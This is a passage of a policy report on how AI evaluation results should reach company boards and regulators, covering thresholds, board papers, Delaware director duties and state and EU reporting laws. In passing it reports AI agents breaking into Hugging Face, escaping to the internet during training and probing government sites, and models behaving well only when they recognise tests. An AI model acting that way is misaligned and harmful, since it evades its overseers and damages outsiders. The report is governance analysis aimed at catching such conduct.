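| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in and test results for Astra | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller-scale training and tests |
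| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape to the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work on less capable models |

The three decisions in this table, made by two companies, are too few to establish that companies restrict a release after a worrying test but stop training only after an accident. Both a worrying test and an accident contributed to the August pause, and OpenAI did not separate their effects in its statement. OpenAI had also restricted internal work with Astra within a day of the worrying test result, but this was only weeks after the break-in, when its staff had good reason to be alert, so nobody can tell whether the result alone would have been enough.

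Public pressure may also have played a part. The September announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The available cases are also a biased sample, because a company that saw a worrying result and did nothing would have no reason to announce it.

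### Deciding in advance

A capability threshold lets a developer decide what to do before it knows the evaluation result. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares policies built on such thresholds to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which limit the losses.

Fixed triggers should shorten delay because they let a company settle the slowest argument in advance, under less pressure. Suppose a company needs five days to test a model, three to agree on what the result means, ten to decide what to do and seven to install a safeguard, for a total of 25 days. Agreeing on the response in advance can save most of the ten days, and if engineers have already built the safeguard, the company can save most of the last seven too.

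A trigger can also make stopping the default when people are unsure, so that those who want to continue have to produce the evidence. Under a monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In February 2020, by contrast, governments that were unsure carried on as before.

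No study has measured whether such rules make AI companies act faster, and Lee County shows how they can fail. The county's plan set a probability that should trigger action, but officials still waited after forecasters reported that probability. The plan was supposed to settle the decision in advance, yet it left them free to reconsider. A company can reduce that freedom by requiring anyone who overrides a trigger to record the reason and tell someone outside the management team. It can't remove the freedom entirely, and probably shouldn't, because a faulty test can also set off a trigger.

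Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that companies are reluctant to bind themselves more tightly because written triggers expose the trade-offs managers make and reduce their flexibility when competitors are moving fast. Setting a trigger well also takes a lot of work. A trigger that fires too easily loses credibility and creates pressure to relax it, much as over-evacuation made Lee County slower to evacuate. If it fires too late, harm can build up unnoticed. Mengesha suggests a public register in which companies and governments would file their planned responses to specified scenarios, possibly with a bond they would lose if they failed to act.

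### When the threshold moves

Developers write their own thresholds, so they can change them, and the reasons they give are often sensible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds, is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's changing practices. A threshold written in 2023 may refer to a test that every model now passes, or describe a danger in a way that researchers no longer find useful.

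Developers learn most about a threshold when a model is close to it, however, which makes the timing of revisions awkward. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, eleven days after disclosing that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. It said the growing risks of developing and testing models inside the company called for a broader approach than the existing framework. The changes it described added safeguards, so this revision appears to have made the rules stricter.

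Revisions can also weaken a safety standard. In May 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic had weakened the security requirements of its ASL-3 standard about a week before activating it for Claude Opus 4. The new version no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, or Anthropic may have been unable to meet it in time, and the date of the change doesn't show which.

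Some policies state when they can be relaxed. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the threshold without it. The rationale is that one company's restraint achieves little once a similar model is available elsewhere. Mengesha objects that such a clause relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm. It also makes each company's commitment depend on its least careful competitor.

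Moving a threshold can make a warning disappear without anyone having decided to ignore it. Suppose a company has promised to add a safeguard when a model passes half of a set of hacking tasks. A new model passes 55%, but the team concludes that the tasks were too easy and replaces them with harder ones, of which the model passes 30%. The new test may well be better, but a board that sees only the second result will not know that the model crossed the original threshold.

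The company can avoid this by reporting the result under both versions and keeping the old commitment in force until someone outside the test team approves the change. Thresholds that require an estimate can lead to a similar dispute even when nobody changes the wording, as with METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

Uncertainty about a threshold may also weaken cooperation between companies. Mengesha cites experiments in which each player could pay into a fund to prevent a shared catastrophe. When players did not know how much the group needed to contribute, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Companies that don't know where their rivals would stop, or whether that point will move, are in a similar position. But the comparison is loose, because the players could not talk to regulators or inspect one another's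 work.

### How these readers differ from residents

The people who receive evaluation results can change the hazard itself. A developer can retrain a model, restrict its tools or decline to release it, whereas Florida residents could only get out of Hurricane Ian's way. A warning to a developer should therefore start with what could reduce the danger at its source. Unlike residents facing a storm, a developer can also change how the hazard is measured, by ordering another test, choosing a different threshold or redefining the result.

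Developers also bear the burden of precautions, while most of the harm would often fall on others. OpenAI described the cost and delay of its new security measures as great, and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Competitors don't have to take the same measures. When The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported on the August pause, Anthropic was saying it did not need to slow down.

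The cost-loss rule shows how much this can matter. If the developer bears only a share *s* of the loss *L*, then from its own point of view the precaution pays when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*s* × *L*).

In the earlier example, a precaution costing $5 million against a loss of $500 million was worthwhile at any probability above 1%. If the company would bear only a tenth of that loss, the precaution is worthwhile for the company only above 10%. At a probability of 4%, it is worthwhile for society but not for the company. A clearer report would not remove this difference, because the company and society may agree on the probability. Liability, regulation or a director's conscience might. A family deciding whether to evacuate has less of this problem, since it bears both the burden of leaving and most of the danger of staying.

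Finally, officials and executives often employ the person who warns them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry raised a related concern about Northern Ireland, where the chief medical officer was also part of the health department's management. It recommended making the post independent so that nobody would see the advice as representing the department's interests. In a company, testers may soften a finding that threatens a launch, and executives who know this may discount reassurance from them. But executives can also judge a colleague's record over many years and question that person in private, which may make an insider more persuasive than any outsider. Research on public warnings can't show which effect is larger, because the people studied rarely have any power over the sender.

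## What does a board need in order to decide?

Directors seldom meet the people who run the tests. A finding usually reaches the board through a team leader, a head of safety and a chief executive, each of whom may shorten or soften it. If an important caveat has an 80% chance of being kept in each rewrite, the chance that it remains after four rewrites is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### A slide about the shuttle Columbia

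In January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers assessed the damage while Columbia was in orbit, and managers concluded that the shuttle was not in danger. Sixteen days after launch, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced one of the engineers' briefing slides, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". It included an analysis of the slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The title referred partly to a computer model called Crater, which had predicted more damage than the debris caused in tests. A manager who read the title would assume the model's predictions erred on the side of caution.

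In the last lines of the slide, the engineers gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The foam was 640 times as large as the test debris (a later analysis reduced this to 400), so the tests couldn't show whether Crater would overestimate the damage from a piece that size. Tufte suggested retitling the slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from barely detectable damage to damage that would kill everyone on board.

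Much more information was lost as it passed up to senior managers. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after they cut it to fit the schedule, and the managers in charge of the mission then discussed a three-minute version. Engineers at another NASA centre raised concerns in emails that never reached those managers. Foam had hit a booster on a flight three months earlier, but nobody mentioned it at the review before Columbia's launch. The investigators concluded that information generally gets shorter and simpler as it moves up an organisation, and that people can come to treat a problem as harmless after hearing the same conclusion often enough.

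A better title might not have saved the crew. Managers had refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, which would have shown them more than any slide, and some said afterwards that they couldn't have done anything about the damage anyway. But the same mistake is easy to make in a report to a board. A slide titled "Biology tests indicate low risk" could mention only in its last line that the model had no internet access during the tests, although customers will give it access.

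### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Columbia's engineers put the bad news on the slide, even if few people noticed it, but others leave such news out. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance to share bad news the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked American students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time. In the scenario, the friend then asked whether they knew the result. On a scale from 1 to 7, students' average reluctance to share it was 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email made no difference. The fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than the fear of being blamed.

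Such kindness may matter less between a test team and a board, but people also hold back bad news from strangers. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities and counted how many the finders returned. In every city except Madrid, finders returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news, but only when the message was important. Unlike the students' answers, this is observed behaviour, and the finders had no career at stake.

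Software projects resemble AI development more closely, because staff have to tell their superiors that something expensive isn't working. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that 60% of status reports on high-risk projects are biased, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, which implies that about 40% of reports are too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. The estimate comes from a simulation based on a few risk experts and 56 project managers, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

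*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) tested what makes people report a failing project by varying how much harm the failure would do and whether anyone had behaved wrongly. People who thought that someone should report the bad news felt more responsible for reporting it themselves, which made them less reluctant to do so. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly. It again found that people who thought someone should report the news felt more responsible for doing so, but this time those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command. A company therefore can't rely on a sense of duty to get bad news past a tester's manager.

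Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, concluded from a laboratory experiment that employees may report more bad news if managers stress how little time is left to correct defects before delivery. They also found that employees can be more willing to report a problem when an outside supplier is at fault. By the same logic, a test team may find it easier to report a flaw in a purchased tool than one in a colleague's safeguard.

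Directors can also cause the problem by not listening. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* warns that senior executives often ignore bad news that employees report. Staff who have seen that happen have less reason to risk reporting bad news again.

### What Delaware law requires

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe the company. The central case is a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting important information to them.

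Delaware's supreme court confirmed in 2006 that directors breach the Caremark duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the warning signs it brings up. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Since 2019, however, courts have refused to dismiss several suits about safety.

| Case | What shareholders alleged | Ruling |
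|---|---|---|
| Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) | Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular discussion of the subject, although managers had received reports of contamination | Suit could proceed |
| Clovis Oncology (2019) | Directors saw that managers were counting drug-trial results that the trial's own rules excluded, and did nothing | Suit could proceed |
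| Boeing (2021) | Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem | Suit could proceed |
| SolarWinds (2022) | Hackers broke into thousands of customers' systems. Board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but the full board had not discussed it for about two years | Dismissed |

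In Marchand, the defendants pointed out that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court replied that this did not show that directors had tried to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The Boeing court applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety. These rulings came before any trial, when the judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

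An AI developer's board that never sees evaluation results would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's board. Misuse of the company's models could kill people, its managers hold reports about that danger, and the minutes would show no sign that directors had asked for them. If the board does receive results, a finding that a model may have crossed a threshold could count as a red flag. The closest comparison is Clovis, whose directors had a test protocol and could see that managers weren't following it.

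Apparently no Delaware court has yet ruled on a claim of this kind about dangerous AI capabilities, and the SolarWinds decision shows why one might fail. The judge doubted that directors are liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks, as opposed to violations of the law. Boeing and Blue Bell operated under detailed safety rules, while AI developers have far fewer, although some now exist. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the company's Frontier Compliance Framework as its way of complying with one such law, California's SB 53. Breaking a commitment made under such a law would look more like the conduct in the successful cases than breaking a voluntary promise would.

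The Caremark duty also gives the public little direct protection. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf for the company's losses, usually after a disaster, so the victims of an attack get nothing from the case. The duty is also easy to meet, because a board that receives a quarterly slide rating every risk "low" has a reporting system, and a court would probably not ask whether the directors understood the slide.

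The written record of a frank discussion is usually the directors' best defence. Delaware's courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith after considering the relevant information, even if it turns out badly. Lawyers may see a clear warning as a liability because it proves that directors knew of the danger, but a vague paper would protect them poorly.

### How results reach the top at OpenAI and Anthropic

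Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and its safeguards, then advises the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI approved Astra's launch this way. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

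The committee can use these substantial powers only if it learns of a problem in time. The framework gives it "visibility" into the process, which could mean anything from reading every safety report to hearing a summary after the launch. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and it could use the revision to list the findings that must go to the committee immediately.

Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the underlying capability report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, the Trust can elect members of the board and, over time, a majority of them.

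Anthropic now also publishes risk reports every three to six months, shares them with the board and the Trust, and opens them to independent outside review. The hub does not specify whether the Trust can order such a review or choose the reviewer. Those powers would matter most when managers and the Trust disagree, since a reviewer chosen by managers may not examine the question that worries the trustees. The Trust has some influence through its power to elect directors, but replacing a board to get a report reviewed would be slow.

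Risk reports are too infrequent to be the board's only source of information. OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cyber abilities changed within four weeks. If a similar change came just after a six-monthly report, directors who relied on the reports would hear about it five months late.

Staff sometimes also need to bypass their managers. Anthropic has an emergency alert system, a forum for general concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety commitments. An anonymous channel helps with the reluctance that Petter and colleagues found, provided the reports don't reach the manager concerned. However, few people may know about a test result, so a manager can often guess who reported it.

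### What directors knew in 2023

A board that doesn't trust its information can fare badly, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

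Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new board had commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. The firm concluded that the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety or security, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

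The two accounts differ on whether Altman misled the directors, but even without any intent to deceive, managers could have thought the ChatGPT launch too minor to mention. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its technology was similar to what was already available to developers. A board can prevent such misunderstandings by agreeing in advance which events managers must report, such as a new public product, a result near a threshold or a change to a test.

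### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

In October 2026 the question was whether staff could speak freely, including to an outside evaluator. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what the researchers had done.

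The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

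Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the researchers sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and also made it public. The recipients included people responsible for hearing about safety problems, but the letter reached them after the researchers had lost their jobs.

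The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. An AI developer has good reasons to control information about its security and its models, and a researcher can breach a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But Chan also reports that the researchers feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are still safe, and the cautious ones will avoid all of them. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but few people want to risk their jobs to test that protection.

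The board could reduce this effect without revealing confidential details. It could have someone outside management examine the dismissals, then publish a rule on what staff may share with an evaluator and whom to ask when they are unsure.

### Auditors and board committees by January

The US government has also asked companies to involve their boards. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI that set no dates for its commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published in December for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

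| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

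These commitments are voluntary, and the companies need only "aim" to hold the committee meeting. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. The committee may therefore meet before it has an audit to discuss, and on the same day that the standards come into force. It could then check that the standards exist, but hardly whether they work. The commitment to hire an auditor also doesn't specify how much assurance the audit will provide, which can vary widely.

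The accord could still matter, because a company that has announced a safety committee will find it harder to explain why the committee never saw a worrying result. A Delaware court might also consider the minutes of that first meeting, since Blue Bell and Boeing got into legal trouble partly because they had no such committee.

But auditors can make reporting worse. Keil and colleagues studied nine software projects in one US state's government, where an oversight board could cut off a project's funding. They conducted 118 interviews with 95 people. Some project teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and added nothing, so they began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and examined the teams more closely, which made the teams even more defensive.

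Interviews in one state can't show how common this is, but the pattern is plausible at an AI company whose auditor can delay a launch. The committee can watch for it by hearing from the auditor and the test team separately. It should also not treat every correction to an earlier report as evidence of dishonesty, or staff will learn not to make corrections.

### What to put in the board paper

A board paper is written to get a decision from directors, whereas a system card mainly describes a model. The table lists a board paper's essential contents, with examples from an imaginary launch.

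| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision | "Should we release the model to all customers on 12 March?" |
| The options and their costs | "Release now; release with a stronger filter, for $20 million; or wait two weeks for another test, for $3 million" |
| The default | "If the board doesn't decide by 10 March, the model stays restricted to its current testers" |
| The strongest dissent | "The head of biology testing would not release it, for the reasons she gives below" |
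| What would change the advice | "We would drop the filter if novices did no better with the model than without it" |

A board paper should begin with the decision the board has to make, because a director who doesn't know what it is can't tell which results matter. In many papers, the board is asked only to "note" a finding. That may be appropriate for routine information, but it lets everyone leave the meeting believing that someone else will act.

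A board needs to know the costs because more testing nearly always sounds prudent, and directors can choose it to avoid a hard decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, in which case releasing it without a stronger filter would cause $500 million of harm. The expected loss from releasing it without the filter is $50 million. The filter costs $20 million and, for simplicity, is assumed to prevent all the harm, so adding it is better than releasing the model without it.

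A perfect test would be better still. The company would pay $3 million for the test and would need the $20 million filter only in the 10% of cases where the test found the ability, for an average of $5 million. But suppose the test would miss the ability half the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability would be

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%.

The expected loss without the filter would still be about $26 million, so the company should install the filter whatever the test shows, and waiting would waste $3 million. With these figures, the test is worth waiting for only if it would miss the ability less than about 31% of the time. A paper that offers another test as an option should state how likely the test is to miss the ability and which result would change the decision.

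What happens if the board makes no decision deserves its own line, because doing nothing is also a choice. Columbia's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, without the pictures they needed to prove it, and the mission would continue as planned unless they did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA's managers should instead have required proof that the shuttle was safe. An AI company may not want that rule for every small release, since proof of safety is often impossible. But before directors postpone a decision, they should know what will happen in the meantime.

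Dissent is especially likely to be left out as information moves up an organization. The night before the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that built its boosters advised against launching in the cold. A senior executive told one of the managers to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the managers overruled the engineers. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that the company had first advised against launching.

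Dissenters should write their own paragraph, since colleagues who disagree with them may weaken the argument without meaning to. The paper should also report any dissent that has since been withdrawn. A director would want to know, for example, that some staff in Anthropic's February survey first gave more worrying answers. A board may give a single determined objector too much weight. The paper can reduce this risk by stating how many of the people who examined the evidence agree with the objection.

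A board needs to know what would change the advice so that directors can judge whether the advice depends on evidence at all. If the advisers can't name any result that would change their minds, someone has probably already made the decision.

### How long should it be?

Directors have many other subjects to cover, and few will study a 186-page document like Anthropic's August risk report before a meeting. But a two-page paper can leave them confident without understanding the results. The Columbia investigators criticised both extremes. They were surprised at how often NASA gave them slides instead of technical reports, but they also found that its list of 5,396 shuttle hazards was extremely difficult to manage. NASA had already recorded the possibility that foam and other debris could hit the shuttle's heat protection.

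Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a company should check whether the decision-maker understands the safety argument, since a good document no longer proves that anyone does. Teams work under time pressure, and AI systems can now produce coherent-looking safety arguments that nobody involved has really understood.

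In one method, the decision-maker prepares a short statement arguing that they understand enough to make this decision. They must be able to explain the argument, reason with it, predict outcomes in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. A director may rely on experts for some points but must justify doing so.

The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI catastrophe. They were able to devise tests of understanding but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. A full version would take hours of each director's time, and some directors might resent being tested.

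A board could use a lighter version. The paper could be two pages long, with the evidence in an appendix that one or two directors have agreed to read in full. Before the vote, another director could explain in their own words why the testers think the model is safe enough and what could prove them wrong. If the testers have to correct that explanation on an important point, the board isn't ready to vote, and the default in the paper applies until it is.

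## What must regulators be told, and what can they do with it?

A director can ask to see anything the company knows about its models, but a regulator mostly learns what the law requires developers to report and can respond only with the powers the law provides.

### The duties in three laws

California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) closely follows SB 53.

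Both state laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Its duties are broad, and the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice (2025) fills in the details. Companies must show that they comply with the Act, either by signing the Code or in some other way.

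| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Reports on a new model | Public summary of risk assessments and their results, by release day | The same | Full report to the European AI Office by release day, or up to 15 working days later if the company sends an interim report |
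| Reports on internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on a schedule the office accepts | Description of internal uses, as part of the report on the model |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
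| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and staff disclosures | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Trade secrets and other confidential information; companies publish summaries where these help to manage the risk |
| What the authorities can do | Review reports and pass them to other parts of government; sue for up to $1 million per violation | The same, but up to $3 million for repeat violations; also write new reporting rules | Demand documents, test the model, and have the company reduce the risk or restrict or withdraw the model; fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

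Neither state law lets the office that receives a report stop a release. The EU's powers are much stronger. The AI Act calls some of them "requests", but the European Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

The state penalties are also small. A developer has to earn more than $500 million a year to count as large, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its revenue. Late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

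The state laws turn some voluntary promises into duties, because a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 because it had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. That makes it harder to move a threshold quietly, though the developer still sets the threshold.

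### The break-in that nobody had to report

The first big test of SB 53 was the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but the law did not cover it. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. The term covers death or injury caused by a model escaping control or by an outsider getting hold of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases a catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

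A break-in that hurts nobody and does modest damage therefore doesn't count, even if it shows that the next model could do much worse. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to alert officials early, because an incident meets most of these definitions only after people have been hurt.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway and then asked for a stronger law. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or testing. The amended law would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in but leave out many other ways a model can affect outsiders.

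California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other laws. His office opened an investigation in September, later served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal demand for information), and sued on 16 November. San Jose Inside's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. He wants a court to impose penalties and make the company change its practices. The case shows that officials can act on an incident that the AI law doesn't require anyone to report, although they learn about it later and from whatever the company chooses to disclose.

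California may soon ask for more. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting, compulsory outside testing, and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

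These recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom signed two bills on auditing in 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations". A California Assembly committee analysis calls these organisations "effectively super-auditors", which could judge whether a model does better than the legal minimum.

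### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its risk assessments when it makes a model available to others. The developer's staff can therefore use a model for months before the public can scrutinise those assessments. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains why models used inside the company that develops them can be more dangerous than public ones. They are usually more capable. They may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, and staff sometimes use versions without the usual refusals. The main dangers are that a model misbehaves on its own initiative or that an insider misuses or steals it.

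The quarterly summaries in the state laws are meant to tell officials about this risk, but they can arrive too late. If a model's six weeks of internal use start on a random day, there is a 54% chance that they fall entirely between two reports 13 weeks apart. The office would then first read about the internal use after the model was public. An early draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments. The final law lets them send a confidential summary, so outsiders can't step in if the office reads it late or doesn't understand it.

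The laws also let developers decide what to put in the summary. Delaney and colleagues therefore propose a common report that would suit all three legal systems. A developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If something later undermined the argument that the model was safe, the developer would have 14 days to send an update. Developers would still submit the quarterly report, in case many small changes added up to a large one.

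Under this rule, when an agent's escape to the internet undermined OpenAI's safety case in September, the company would have had two weeks to explain to the regulator why continuing was safe.

The report would cover three factors for each danger.

| Factor | Question about the model | Question about an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Could it do serious harm without anyone noticing? | How much would the model add to what this person could already do? |
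| Motive | Does it misbehave when it seems to be unobserved? | How does the company vet its staff? |
| Opportunity | What can it access, and who is watching? | Who can use the model, and what do the logs record? |

Delaney and colleagues think arguments about means are the most likely to weaken over time, because models keep improving. METR relied mainly on such an argument when it agreed with Anthropic's "low" rating in October.

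The proposal would put details about insiders in a separate confidential annex, since describing the company's monitoring could help someone evade it. It also suggests that developers consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the report.

### Stating the case against yourself

Delaney and colleagues also want every report to give the strongest counterarguments to its safety conclusion. A company that considers sabotage unlikely because its model behaved well in tests might write, "The model recognised many of these tests, so its good behaviour may not continue in ordinary use." The company would then explain why it still believes its conclusion, or make a weaker claim.

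This would help a regulator more than a board. Directors can call in the head of testing and ask what worries her, but a state official may have no specialist on the subject and only a summary to read. The EU Code has a related requirement that developers describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

A company can choose a weak counterargument and easily refute it, so, as in a board paper, someone who disagrees should write this part, such as an employee or an external evaluator. If everyone who examined the evidence agrees, the report could give the objection that took longest to resolve.

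Company lawyers may object that a written counterargument could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but it does not stop the attorney general from using one in court. But the law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, and a report that discloses the best reason for doubt is much harder to call misleading.

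Developers should also explain what they leave out. Otherwise an official can't tell whether they left out a test because it was irrelevant or because nobody thought of it. Delaney and colleagues give the example of METR, which said it had not needed certain sabotage tests for GPT-5 because the model's abilities were too limited.

### Sorting what arrives

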